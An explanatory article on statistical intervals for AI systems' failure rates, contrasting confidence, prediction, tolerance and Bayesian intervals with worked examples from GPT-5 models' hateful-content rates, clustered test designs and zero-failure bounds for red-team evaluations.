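# Prediction intervals and confidence intervals for a new AI system's failure rate

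## What a confidence interval and a prediction interval each say

A confidence interval is a range for a fixed quantity that nobody can observe directly, most often an average. A prediction interval is a range for an outcome that has not happened yet, such as the next measurement. Statisticians compute both from the same data. Readers easily confuse them because both come with a percentage, usually 95%, and both are often written as an estimate followed by a plus-or-minus.

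A *system* is one released or candidate AI model together with the settings and safeguards it runs with. Its *failure rate* is the share of its uses, under stated conditions, that end in a defined failure, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that contain hateful content. Suppose a developer has measured this rate for several past systems. A confidence interval shows how precisely the developer knows the average rate of systems of that kind. Anyone using those measurements to decide about the next release needs a prediction interval, which shows where that one system's rate is likely to fall.

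A die shows how far apart the two can be. The faces of a fair six-sided die average 3.5. Someone who did not know this could estimate the average by rolling. After 100 rolls a 95% confidence interval would typically run from about 3.2 to 3.8, and after 10,000 rolls from about 3.47 to 3.53. Further rolling would shrink it as far as anyone cared to go. The prediction interval for the next roll stays at about 1 to 6 the whole time, because the uncertainty about a single roll lies in the die and no amount of rolling removes it. (It is "about" 1 to 6 because a single roll has no exact 95% interval: all six faces cover 100% of rolls, and leaving one out covers 83%.)

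An AI developer is worse off than the person with the die, because the developer has only a few past systems to go on and nobody knows in advance which failure rates are possible.

### Uses within a system, systems within a class

Chance affects the failure rates of AI systems at two levels. The lower level is the individual uses of one system. Each use either ends in the defined failure or does not, and the system's true failure rate is the share that would fail over an unlimited number of uses under the same conditions. A tester sees only some of those uses, so the measured rate differs from the true rate by some amount, called the *sampling error*, which tends to shrink as the tester examines more uses.

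The upper level covers the systems within a class. Even with unlimited testing of every past system, their true failure rates would still differ, because developers train, configure and safeguard each system differently. The standard deviation of the true rates across systems is the *between-system spread*, written τ (tau), which statisticians usually measure on a logarithmic scale. Testing the old systems more thoroughly improves the estimate of τ but does not make τ smaller.

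Figures from OpenAI show both levels. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled real ChatGPT conversations with four successive models, had an automated grader label the replies, and counted how many fell into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour. The rate of hateful content per 100,000 replies was 11.4 for GPT-5, 38.0 for GPT-5.1, 17.8 for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 sample had about 700,000 replies, of which roughly 270 were labelled hateful. Sampling error alone leaves that model's true rate between about 34 and 44 per 100,000. The highest rate among the four models is more than three times the lowest, so for this kind of failure, most of the uncertainty about a fifth model would come from the upper level, the differences between models.

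The two levels are a simplification, because rates can also change within a deployment. Williams and colleagues also tracked the rates over time and found that, in the median category, the rate varied more within one deployment than between one model and the next. They caution that OpenAI was updating its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) during those periods. By the definition above, a model with a new system prompt is a new system, so some of the four figures may be averages over several slightly different systems.

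### The two formulas

Take *k* past systems and, for the moment, treat their failure rates as known exactly. Assume also that the logarithms of the rates follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let *mean* be the average of the *k* logarithms and *s* their standard deviation, which serves as the estimate of τ. The 95% intervals are:

Confidence interval for the average: mean ± t · s/√k

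Prediction interval for the next system: mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k)

The multiplier *t* comes from Student's t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. It is close to 2 when there are many systems and larger when there are few, because *s* is then a poor estimate too.

The extra 1 accounts for the next system's own deviation from the true average. The best forecast for that system is the mean of the past ones, and this forecast can be wrong for two reasons. The mean of *k* systems differs slightly from the true average, with a variance of s²/k. The next system will also differ from the true average, just as each past system did, with a variance of s². The two errors are independent, so their variances add up to s² · (1 + 1/k), and the formula uses the square root of that sum. As *k* grows, 1/k approaches zero, so the total variance approaches s² rather than zero.

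*PREDICTION LIMITS*, a manual page for the statistics software of NIST, the US standards institute, gives a more general interval that connects the two. It bounds the average of *m* new observations, and the square root becomes √(1/k + 1/m). With m = 1, this is the prediction interval above. As *m* grows without limit, 1/m goes to zero and the interval becomes the confidence interval, because the average over an endless run of new systems is the true average. In this sense, a confidence interval is a forecast of the average across all future systems, which is of limited help to someone about to release one of them.

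The four rates for hateful content have a geometric mean of about 23 per 100,000. Their *s* on the log scale is 0.60, or a factor of about 1.8, and *t* for four systems is 3.18. Converted back from logarithms, the confidence interval for the typical rate runs from about 9 to 61 per 100,000, and the prediction interval for a fifth system runs from about 2.7 to 200. The calculation uses logarithms because applying the prediction formula to the raw rates would give a lower limit of about −23 per 100,000, and a rate can't be negative.

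Those numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not a serious forecast. They leave out the sampling error in each rate, which is small here, and they depend heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution, which nobody can check with four points. NIST describes the prediction formula as fairly robust when the data are not quite normal, except when either the old sample or the new one is small. Both are small here, since the forecast uses four old systems to predict one new one.

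A reader who sees "23 per 100,000, 95% interval 9 to 61" may well conclude that the next model's failure rate will fall between 9 and 61, a mistake that trained people also make. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three randomized experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants saw the same findings drawn with the precision of the average, the variability of individual outcomes, or both. Those who saw only the precision of the average could overestimate treatment effects by a wide margin, while those who saw both judged more accurately. *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020) reports two earlier experiments in which people offered to pay more for a treatment when they saw its confidence interval than when they saw its prediction interval.

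In medicine, too, the two ranges can point to different decisions. Statisticians who pool clinical trials use the same two levels, with patients inside trials and trials inside a class, in what they call a random-effects model. Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, reanalysed six trials of intravenous iron for heart failure. The average effect was beneficial, but with every method they tried, the prediction interval for a future trial's true effect included the possibility of no benefit. In their other example, six comparisons of an anticoagulant with placebo or control for preventing strokes, the prediction intervals contained only beneficial effects, so the average was also a fair guide to the next setting.

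### What the 95% refers to

For both intervals, the 95% describes how the method performs over many repetitions. In each repetition of the confidence interval procedure, someone would draw a new set of past systems from the same class, measure them, and compute a new interval. The true average would stay the same, but the interval would change. A 95% method produces intervals that contain the true average in 95% of the repetitions. Any one interval, such as 9 to 61, either contains the average or does not, and the 95% is not the probability that it does.

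In each repetition for a prediction interval, the experimenter computes the interval from the past systems, then brings in one new system and checks whether the interval contains its failure rate. The method is a 95% method if 95% of the intervals contain their new system's rate.

A method's *coverage* is the share of its intervals that contain what they were meant to contain. Actual coverage can differ from the stated level. Noma and Schwarzer measured actual coverage by simulation. For each scenario, they generated 5,000 artificial sets of trials, computed a prediction interval from each set, drew one new true effect to go with it and counted how often the interval contained that effect. The conventional methods' coverage fell substantially short of 95% when there were few trials, most visibly with five. According to *Frequentist performances of Bayesian prediction intervals for random-effects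 meta-analysis* (2019), the shortfall of the simplest method is a particular problem below 20 trials. A stated level of 95% can therefore be wrong, and it is most likely to be wrong when the record is short, as it is for most AI developers.

Mark Nelson's note *You might want a tolerance interval* points out that a single 95% prediction interval may contain more or less than 95% of future values, because the figure holds only on average over repetitions of the whole procedure. This is true even of a method with perfect coverage. For example, an interval computed from four past systems will be too narrow for most later systems if those four happen to have similar failure rates, and wider than necessary if their rates happen to be far apart.

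Someone who wants to fix one range now and apply it to many future systems needs a *tolerance interval*, which has two percentages. A method for 95/95 tolerance intervals produces, in 95% of repetitions, a range that contains the true rates of at least 95% of all systems in the class. Meeting both percentages requires a wide range, which for the four rates above would run from about 0.5 to about 1,100 per 100,000. A regulator who sets a common limit for a whole class might want this, but a developer with one candidate to assess does not. Luko and Brown, in an overview of statistical intervals for the standards organisation ASTM, also say that the choice of interval depends on its purpose.

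### Exchangeability

In all these repetitions, we assume that the new system comes from the same source as the old ones. According to an ASTM explainer, a prediction interval requires the future sample to come from the same population or process, under the same conditions, as the original one. This condition suits products like metal rods, but nobody draws AI systems at random from a population, and developers deliberately make each one different from the last.

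A weaker condition, *exchangeability*, is enough. It is the judgement that, before seeing results, nothing distinguishes the new system's rate from those of the past systems. One test is to imagine the rates of all the systems, including the new one, on shuffled, unlabelled cards. If an informed person would have no reason to bet on any particular card as the new system's, the rates are exchangeable for that person. The rates do not have to be similar. Formally, reordering the rates does not change their joint probability distribution. A result proved by Bruno de Finetti connects exchangeability to the two levels. If an exchangeable sequence could continue without end, its values behave like independent draws from one common, unknown distribution.

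Exchangeability alone is enough to give a prediction interval, without assuming a bell curve. If *k* past rates and one new rate are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new rate has a 1/(k + 1) chance of being the highest and the same chance of being the lowest. The range from the lowest to the highest past rate therefore contains the new one with probability (k − 1)/(k + 1). Before GPT-5.4, the three measured rates for hateful content ran from 11.4 to 38.0, so that range was a 50% prediction interval, and the new rate of 39.0 fell just outside it. A 95% interval of this kind requires 39 past systems. The formula with *t* and *s* gives a 95% interval from four because it also assumes a bell curve.

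The judgement can also be plainly false. If the developer has given the new model a filter to stop hateful replies, an informed person would expect one of the lowest failure rates, and the 95% no longer applies, whichever formula produced the interval.

### Bayesian intervals

Bayesian statistics assigns probabilities to the unknown quantities themselves. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution describing beliefs about the average rate and the spread before seeing the data, and combines it with the data to get the updated distribution, called the *posterior*. A *credible interval*, the counterpart of the confidence interval, is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability for a fixed quantity such as the average. A *predictive interval*, the counterpart of the prediction interval, is a range that contains the next system's rate with 95% probability. To compute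 it, the analyst averages the predictions for that rate over the possible values of the average and the spread, weighting them by their posterior probability.

With a Bayesian interval, we can say what most people want to say, that the next system's rate has a 95% probability of lying between the two limits, given the model, the prior and the data. If the values are normally distributed and the prior is the usual one that favours no particular average or spread, the Bayesian calculation gives exactly the same intervals as the two formulas above. For the four GPT-5 models, these are again 9 to 61 and 2.7 to 200.

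Changing the prior changes the limits, and the change can be large when there are few systems, because four rates contain little information about τ. A 95% probability under the prior also doesn't guarantee 95% coverage in repeated use. Noma and Schwarzer note that the coverage of Bayesian prediction intervals can depend on the prior and may be unsatisfactory when an analysis includes only a few studies.

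## Stating which quantity the interval must cover

Someone who asks for an interval for "the failure rate" may mean any of four quantities: the average rate of a class of systems, the new system's own true rate, the number of failures in its next *m* uses, or whether its next use fails. Different decisions depend on each, and an interval for one can badly mislead someone who needs another. The example is again the rates of hateful content in OpenAI's four GPT-5 models, though four systems are too few for a serious forecast.

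### Four quantities and their decisions

The average rate matters to someone comparing development practices. Suppose a developer removes hateful text from the training data of some models and leaves it in for others. To learn whether the filtering works, the developer needs a confidence interval for the difference between the two groups' average rates. An effective practice can still produce a bad system, though. If filtering halved the typical rate, and the between-system spread in both groups were 0.60 on the log scale, as it is among the four GPT-5 models, a new filtered model would still have a higher rate than a new unfiltered one about one time in five.

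Whether to approve a release depends on the candidate system's own failure rate. Before anyone has tested the candidate, the right range is a prediction interval, which for a fifth model ran from 2.7 to 200 hateful replies per 100,000. Once testers have examined a sample of the candidate's replies, they can also compute a confidence interval for its rate, such as the 34 to 44 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. An approver can't tell from the term "confidence interval" alone whether the range is for the candidate's own rate, which is useful for the decision, or for the average of its predecessors, which can give false comfort.

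Approvers also tend to care only about the upper end of the range, because a low failure rate is no reason to refuse a release. A one-sided 95% prediction limit puts the whole 5% chance of error on the high side. For the fifth model, this limit is about 114 per 100,000, compared with 200 at the top of the two-sided interval. If the highest acceptable rate were 150, the two limits would lead to opposite decisions, so the approver should choose between them before seeing the numbers.

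A manager who staffs the team that responds to incidents needs to predict the number of failures. In a million replies from GPT-5.4, a rate of 34 to 44 per 100,000 means 340 to 440 hateful ones. The 95% prediction interval for the count is slightly wider, about 330 to 450, because chance also affects how many failures occur in that million. Chance matters much more in small samples. Even if the manager knew that the rate was exactly 39 per 100,000, the next 10,000 replies would contain from one to eight hateful ones only about 96% of the time. These figures assume that failures occur independently. A user who keeps provoking the model would produce them in bursts and make the count harder to predict. For an untested fifth model, uncertainty about the rate matters more than these effects, and the range for a million replies is roughly 27 to 2,000. The manager also has to forecast *m*, the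 number of times people will use the system.

### Whether the next use fails

An interval is almost no help to someone who is about to rely on one output, for example by publishing a chatbot's reply unread, and wants to know whether that output is a failure. A forecaster can predict "no failure", "failure" or "one or the other", and a 95% prediction is the narrowest of these that is correct at least 95% of the time. If the failure rate is below 5%, the prediction is "no failure". If the rate is between 5% and 95%, the prediction has to be "one or the other", which is always correct but gives no information about the output.

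The 95% prediction is therefore "no failure" both for a system that fails in 4% of its uses and for one that fails in 0.004%, although the first is a thousand times more likely to fail. The prediction also stays the same if a developer runs a million tests and learns that the rate is close to 0.04%, rather than only that it is below 5%. A forecaster who always predicted "no failure" without looking at any data would miss every failure but still achieve at least 95% coverage for every system with a rate below 5%.

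In *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, Recht (2026) describes a prediction interval as a way of turning a forecast of a number into a yes-or-no event with a probability, such as a 95% chance that GDP will grow by between 0 and 7% in a given quarter. Whether the next use fails is already a yes-or-no event, so the forecaster only has to state its probability.

That probability is the average of the rates the system might have, weighted by how likely each is. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the next use has a 2% chance of failing. The four measured rates for hateful content average about 27 per 100,000, which gives a rough probability of 1 in 3,800 for a reply from a fifth model. The average of 27 is higher than the typical rate of 23 because the typical rate was a geometric mean, which gives less weight to high rates. An interval around the 1 in 3,800 would describe the system's rate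 and add no information about the single reply.

The 1 in 3,800 rate applies to a reply picked at random, but the person relying on a reply usually knows more about it, such as what was requested. A request for a soup recipe is much less likely to produce hateful content than a request for jokes about immigrants. Doctors face a similar problem when they apply a risk score to one patient. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) distinguishes errors in a model's estimated parameters, which shrink as the sample grows, from doubts about whether the model has the right form and whether it applies to the patient at hand. Definitions and measurements vary, and clinical practice differs between hospitals and changes over time. A larger sample from the same source doesn't remove those doubts, for patients or for chatbot replies.

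Some AI systems score each output separately, which at least aims at the right quantity. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026) gives the example of a system that reads a newborn's heart scan with some blood-flow data missing and suggests a diagnosis with a belief score of 0.72. Such a score is useful as a probability only if about 72% of the diagnoses that receive it are right. In another of the paper's examples, a model trained on adults reports 95% confidence in a child's diagnosis, and that figure may be unreliable.

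A single result is also very weak evidence about whether a stated probability was right. *Outcome orientation* (2014) describes the habit of judging a decision made under uncertainty by how one case turned out. When a patient does badly on the treatment the statistics supported, this habit can convince doctors that they failed the patient or that the treatment is worthless. Someone reasoning the same way would take one hateful reply as refuting the figure of 1 in 3,800, or one harmless reply as confirming it.

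### Experiments on readers

In *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman used a fictional currency to measure the effect of confusing the two intervals. Participants recruited online imagined a contest in which whoever slid a boulder farther across ice would win 250 "Ice Dollars". Their opponent was equally skilled, but participants could rent a better boulder. It slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one, and individual slides with either boulder had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres. The better boulder would win 57% of the time, so renting it was worth 17.5 Ice Dollars to a player interested only in expected winnings.

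Each participant saw a chart of the two averages, with either 95% confidence intervals for the averages or 95% prediction intervals for single slides. The analysis covered the 1,743 people who passed an attention check. On average, people shown confidence intervals offered 80 Ice Dollars and thought they would win 86% of the time, while those shown prediction intervals offered 50 and put their chances at 67%. The differences were 0.57 standard deviations for the offers and 1.29 for the estimated chances. Both groups were too optimistic, but those who saw prediction intervals were much less so.

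Hofman and colleagues tried several remedies. When the caption described both intervals, the gap in offers narrowed from 30 Ice Dollars to 18 (72 against 54), so the picture still influenced people who had been given the missing information. A second experiment, with 1,830 participants in the analysis, compared four displays. For the same boulder, the average offer was 88 Ice Dollars with confidence intervals, 70 with the same intervals drawn on an axis long enough for the prediction intervals, 52 with prediction intervals, and 49 with an animation that showed one random pair of slides after another.

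Participants in the second experiment also placed balls in bins to show how they expected 100 slides to turn out. All the groups got the averages about right. Those who saw confidence intervals placed the balls too close together, with a standard deviation of about 11 metres instead of 15.3, while those who saw prediction intervals or the animation spread them slightly too widely, with about 17.5. The readers of confidence intervals therefore understood the average but underestimated how much single outcomes vary around it.

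These participants were members of the public, but trained experts made the same kind of mistake in three preregistered experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Showing the experts a chart of both the precision of the average and the variability of outcomes made their judgements more accurate and, on average, did not appear to change their other impressions of the findings. This offers some reassurance to a developer who fears that publishing the wide interval will make the work look worse.

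Experts also struggle with confidence intervals described in words. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* describes a survey in which Hoekstra and colleagues gave 562 Dutch students and researchers six false statements about a confidence interval. Only about 2% recognised all six as false, and experience made practically no difference. García-Pérez and colleagues have criticised the survey's method, so the 2% may not precisely measure how many people understand these intervals.

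### From treatments to failure rates

*Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) extends the evidence for this mistake from medicine and boulders to charts of social outcomes. Showing the variation within groups in these charts made viewers less likely to explain differences between groups by the personal qualities of their members. A reader who sees only the average failure rates of two AI developers' models could similarly conclude that every model from one developer is safer than every model from the other.

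Confusing the two intervals does more harm as the number of past systems grows. The boulder charts summarised 1,000 slides, so the prediction intervals were about 32 times as wide as the confidence intervals. With four systems, the ratio is only 2.2 on the log scale. Under the bell-curve assumption, a 95% confidence interval for the average of four systems would contain the next system's rate about 75% of the time. With 39 systems, it would do so only about 25% of the time.

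Release decisions also differ from the tasks in the experiments. Participants compared two treatments, and misreading the interval made the better one look more effective than it was. An approver compares one system's rate with a ceiling, so the effect of the misreading depends on the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 hateful replies per 100,000, an approver who mistakes the confidence interval of 9 to 61 for a forecast will see no problem, even though the prediction interval extends to 200. With a ceiling of 50, both intervals extend past it, and the misreading might not change the decision. The experiments make it likely that some approvers will misread the interval, but none of them had people approve an AI system, so they can't show how often this would lead to a bad release.

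The remedies may not all carry over either. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) found that animations like the one in the boulder study made people much more accurate when a chart compared two or three quantities. For most questions about a single quantity, accuracy was similar to that with error bars. Comparing one system's failure rate with a fixed ceiling involves only a single quantity, so a static prediction interval may work just as well as an animation.

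### Wording for reports

The experiments support putting the interval that fits the decision in the main chart and the main sentence, because a correct caption under the wrong chart helped only partly. The confidence interval can still appear beside it. Hofman and colleagues point out that omitting confidence intervals altogether could deprive readers of useful information about the averages.

The sentence should also name the quantity and the evidence behind it. A writer should keep the phrase "95% probability" for Bayesian intervals. With the figures for hateful content, the four quantities could read as follows:

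- The average rate of the class: "The typical rate for systems of this kind is 23 hateful replies per 100,000 (95% confidence interval for the typical rate: 9 to 61, from four systems). The rates of single systems vary more than this."
- The new system's own rate: "We predict that the new system's rate will be between 2.7 and 200 hateful replies per 100,000 (95% prediction interval, based on four earlier systems and no tests of this one)."
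- The number of failures in its next *m* uses: "We predict between 27 and 2,000 hateful replies in the new system's first million (95% prediction interval, based on the same four systems)."
- Whether its next use fails: "A reply picked at random from the new system has a chance of roughly 1 in 3,800 of being hateful. For some prompts the chance is much higher."

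## Measuring the failure rate of one system, including when no failure is seen

Suppose testers draw 400 prompts at random from the uses they expect, run a chatbot once on each, and count 8 failures, a measured failure rate of 2%. Someone deciding whether to approve the chatbot needs a confidence interval for its true failure rate, while a manager planning for the next 1,000 uses needs a prediction interval for the number of failures among them.

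### Intervals for the rate

The interval in most textbooks treats the measured rate, written p̂, as if it followed a bell curve around the true one:

Normal interval: p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 8 failures in n = 400 tests, the interval runs from 0.6% to 3.4%. Its margin of error depends on the measured rate, so when that rate is too low by chance, the margin is too small as well. With no failures, the margin is zero, as if 400 clean tests had proved that the system never fails.

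The Wilson interval calculates the margin from each candidate rate instead. It contains every rate p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the true rate were 3.9%, the measured rate would have a standard deviation of 0.97 percentage points, and a result of 2% would be 1.96 standard deviations below the true rate, so 3.9% is the upper limit. The lower limit is 1.0%, so the interval extends further above 2% than below it.

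The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the rate at which 8 or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which 8 or fewer would. Its coverage is never below 95% and usually above it, so the interval is wider than it needs to be.

Bayesian intervals for a rate usually start from a beta prior. A Beta(a, b) prior works like an imaginary record of *a* failures and *b* successes, to which the testers add their real counts. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 8 failures in 400 trials, the posterior from this prior is Beta(9, 393). The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), gives more weight to rates close to 0 or 100%.

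| Method | 95% interval, 8 failures in 400 | 95% interval, 0 failures in 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.63% to 3.37% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 1.02% to 3.90% | 0% to 0.95% |
| Exact | 0.87% to 3.90% | 0% to 0.92% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.03% to 3.89% | 0.01% to 0.92% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.95% to 3.74% | 0.00% to 0.63% |

With 8 failures, every method except the normal one gives nearly the same answer. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured each method's coverage in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples.) They simulated thousands of small tests, with true success rates drawn evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 test items, the 95% normal interval had only 92.5% coverage. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to their stated levels even in much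 smaller tests.

The 92.5% is an average over all rates, and coverage is far lower at the low rates that matter in safety testing. If a system fails in 1% of uses, 100 tests find no failure 37% of the time. The normal interval then shrinks to the single point zero and misses the true rate, so its actual coverage is about 63%.

Bootstrap intervals, which testers get by resampling their own results many times, have the same defect, since resampling 400 successes produces only successes. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated tests of 15 to 100 items and found that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow. Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results.

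All these methods assume that the 8 failures were counted correctly. If an automated grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, about 4 of the 8 are false alarms, and further testing only narrows the interval around the wrong rate. Arawjo recommends correcting for this with prediction-powered inference. People label a random subset of the replies, the analyst estimates the grader's bias from where its labels differ from theirs, and the interval accounts for both the bias and the uncertainty about it. When the squared correlation between the grader's scores and human labels is 0.4, adding the grader's scores helps about as much as having 50% more human labels. Arawjo's software accepts as few as 15 labels, but rare failures require many more. At a failure rate of 2%, 15 random replies would contain no failures about three times in four.

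### Predicting the next 1,000 uses

To predict a count, the analyst has to allow for every rate the system might have. One could do this by simulation: draw a rate from the posterior, simulate 1,000 uses at that rate, count the failures, and repeat. The beta-binomial distribution gives the result directly. With a Beta(a, b) posterior, the probability of *y* failures in the next *m* uses is

P(y) = C(m, y) · B(a + y, b + m − y) / B(a, b)

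where C(m, y) is the number of ways to choose *y* uses out of *m*, and B is the beta function, available in any statistics package. With a = 9, b = 393 and m = 1,000, the 95% prediction interval is 8 to 42 failures. The Jeffreys prior gives 7 to 40.

If the manager knew that the rate was exactly 2%, the interval would be 12 to 29, which is half as wide and reflects chance alone. Multiplying the Wilson limits by 1,000 gives 10 to 39, which reflects only uncertainty about the rate. The two widths do not add up to the width of the full interval, but the variances do add. Chance contributes 22 of the count's variance of 76, and uncertainty about the rate contributes the other 54, or 71%.

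The ratio of ignorance to chance is m/(a + b), here 1,000/402, or roughly the number of future uses divided by the number of tests. The uncertainty in a forecast for the next 40 uses would therefore come mostly from chance, while for the next million uses it would come almost entirely from ignorance of the rate. More tests reduce only the ignorance. After 80 failures in 4,000 tests, the prediction interval for the next 1,000 uses would be about 11 to 31, close to the interval of 12 to 29 for a known rate.

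### Related tests count for less

The calculations so far assume 400 independent tests. Testers often write a few dozen scenarios and vary each one, and a system that fails on one version of a scenario is then more likely to fail on the others. The correlation between results from the same group, written ρ (rho), measures how much they repeat each other. For groups of *g* tests, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

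Design effect = 1 + (g − 1)ρ

The formula comes from adding up a group's results. If each result has variance σ², the sum of *g* independent results has variance gσ². Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the g(g − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of the sum is gσ² · (1 + (g − 1)ρ). The design effect is 1 when ρ = 0 and rises to *g* when ρ = 1, where the whole group counts as a single test.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the consequences on two benchmarks. One of them, GSM-Symbolic, contains many variants of school maths problems generated from each template. A small maths model's results on it had a ρ of 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, 95% intervals that assumed independence contained the model's score on the whole pool 99% of the time. Coverage exceeded 95% because the sample used up a large part of the pool. When the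 100 problems came from only 10 templates, coverage fell to 51%, because the intervals were about as wide as before but the standard deviation of the score had risen from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points.

On SWE-bench Verified, where AI systems fix bugs from 12 software repositories, ρ was only 0.037. Coverage was still 95% for 40 tasks picked at random but 83% when all 40 came from one repository, because even a small ρ can lower coverage when the groups are large.

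If the 400 prompts in the invented example were 40 scenarios with 10 variants each, the maths ρ of 0.74 would give a design effect of 7.7. The 400 tests would then be equivalent to about 52 independent ones, and the Wilson interval would run from 0.4% to 10%. With the SWE-bench ρ of 0.037, they would be equivalent to 300, and the interval would run from 0.9% to 4.3%. Both values of ρ describe how AI systems solve problems, and hateful replies or leaked passwords may not cluster to the same degree.

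Testers can estimate ρ from the new test itself if it has many groups. The usual tool is the clustered standard error, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for AI evaluations. On one reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. This method is unreliable when there are few groups, because they contain little information about how groups differ, and a single group contains none. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own rate reached the right coverage at every sample size.

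Qiu corrected for this by taking ρ from other data and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic tests, and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench. Results from three earlier systems predicted the loss of precision on SWE-bench nearly as well as results from ten, although ρ varied between systems. The correction worked less well when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, with coverage of only 76% for 10 templates. Someone estimating whether an attacker will succeed at least once in 16 attempts would face the same difficulty.

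### The test's own questions and the wider population

Even when the prompts are independent, a system's "failure rate" can mean its rate on the 400 tested prompts or its rate on all prompts of that kind. The NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the corresponding rates of correct answers *benchmark accuracy* and *generalized accuracy*.

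The difference shows up when testers run each prompt many times. Suppose one system always fails on the same 8 of 400 prompts and never on the rest, while another fails 2% of the time on every prompt. Repeated runs would soon establish that both have a failure rate of 2% on those 400 prompts. For the first system, the extra runs would add no information about other prompts, and the interval for the wider population would stay at 1.0% to 3.9%. The sample may, by chance, contain more or fewer failing prompts than is typical. For the second system, each new run is as informative as a new prompt. Real systems fall between these two cases. Miller gives the variance of the average as (V + W/K)/n, where *n* is the number of questions, *K* is the number of runs of each, V is the variance between questions, and W is the average variance between runs of the same question. Increasing *K* reduces only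 the W/K term.

Keller and colleagues analysed the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, shows that on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, intervals are wider for generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on the larger population of questions, than for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may therefore differ clearly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the larger population. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, gives an interval that is valid for the larger population but too wide for the fixed benchmark.

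In the same paper, generalized linear mixed models, which estimate a difficulty for each question and an ability for each AI model, gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. An approver normally cares about the wider population, since users will not restrict themselves to the test prompts. However, no formula can extend the result to uses that the test prompts don't resemble, and the population of "similar questions" may differ from what users ask.

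### No failures in *n* tests

If a system has true rate p, it passes *n* independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that testers can't reject at the 95% level is the one at which a clean result still has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small rates ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. After 400 clean tests, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.75%. (The table's limits for zero failures are higher for the Wilson and exact methods because those intervals reserve only 2.5% for errors on the high side.)

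*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to public sets of harmful requests. No harmful output in 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, and none in 2,100, the largest set reviewed, gives 0.14%. The paper also calculates that a system that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of producing none on a set of 313 prompts. Reducing this chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or 299 for a system that fails once in 100 prompts.

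Related prompts raise the upper limit here too. If 400 tests without a failure provide only as much information as 52 independent ones, the upper limit is nearly 6%. Without any failures, we also can't estimate how strongly failures cluster, so ρ has to come from earlier systems.

### The chance of a first failure

An upper limit on the rate doesn't say how likely the system is to fail soon. For that the analyst again averages over the possible rates. With a uniform prior and *n* clean tests, the chance of no failure in the next *m* uses is the average of (1 − p)ᵐ, weighted by how well each rate explains the clean tests:

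∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Under a uniform prior, a system that has passed all 400 of its tests has about a 50% chance of failing at least once in its next 400 uses. The Jeffreys prior gives 29%. More generally, when the number of future uses *m* equals the number of tests *n*, and *n* is large, a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior gives a chance of about 1 − (½)ᵃ. The result therefore depends on *a*, the number of imaginary failures in the prior, and hardly at all on *n*. The 95% upper prediction limit for the number of failures in the next 400 uses is four under the uniform prior and two under the Jeffreys prior.

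The two priors disagree because a clean record gives little information about where the rate lies below 3/n. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses would probably pass 400 tests, and so would one that fails once in a million. The forecast therefore depends on how probable the prior makes each rate, and neither prior is as neutral as it looks. Before any testing, the uniform prior gives only a 0.1% probability to rates below 1 in 1,000, while the Jeffreys prior gives them 2%. If no failure occurs, more testing doesn't bring the two forecasts together when they always cover as many future uses as there were tests. The gap does shrink when the number of future uses is fixed. After 40,000 clean tests, the chance of a failure in the next 400 uses is 1% under the uniform prior and 0.5% under Jeffreys.

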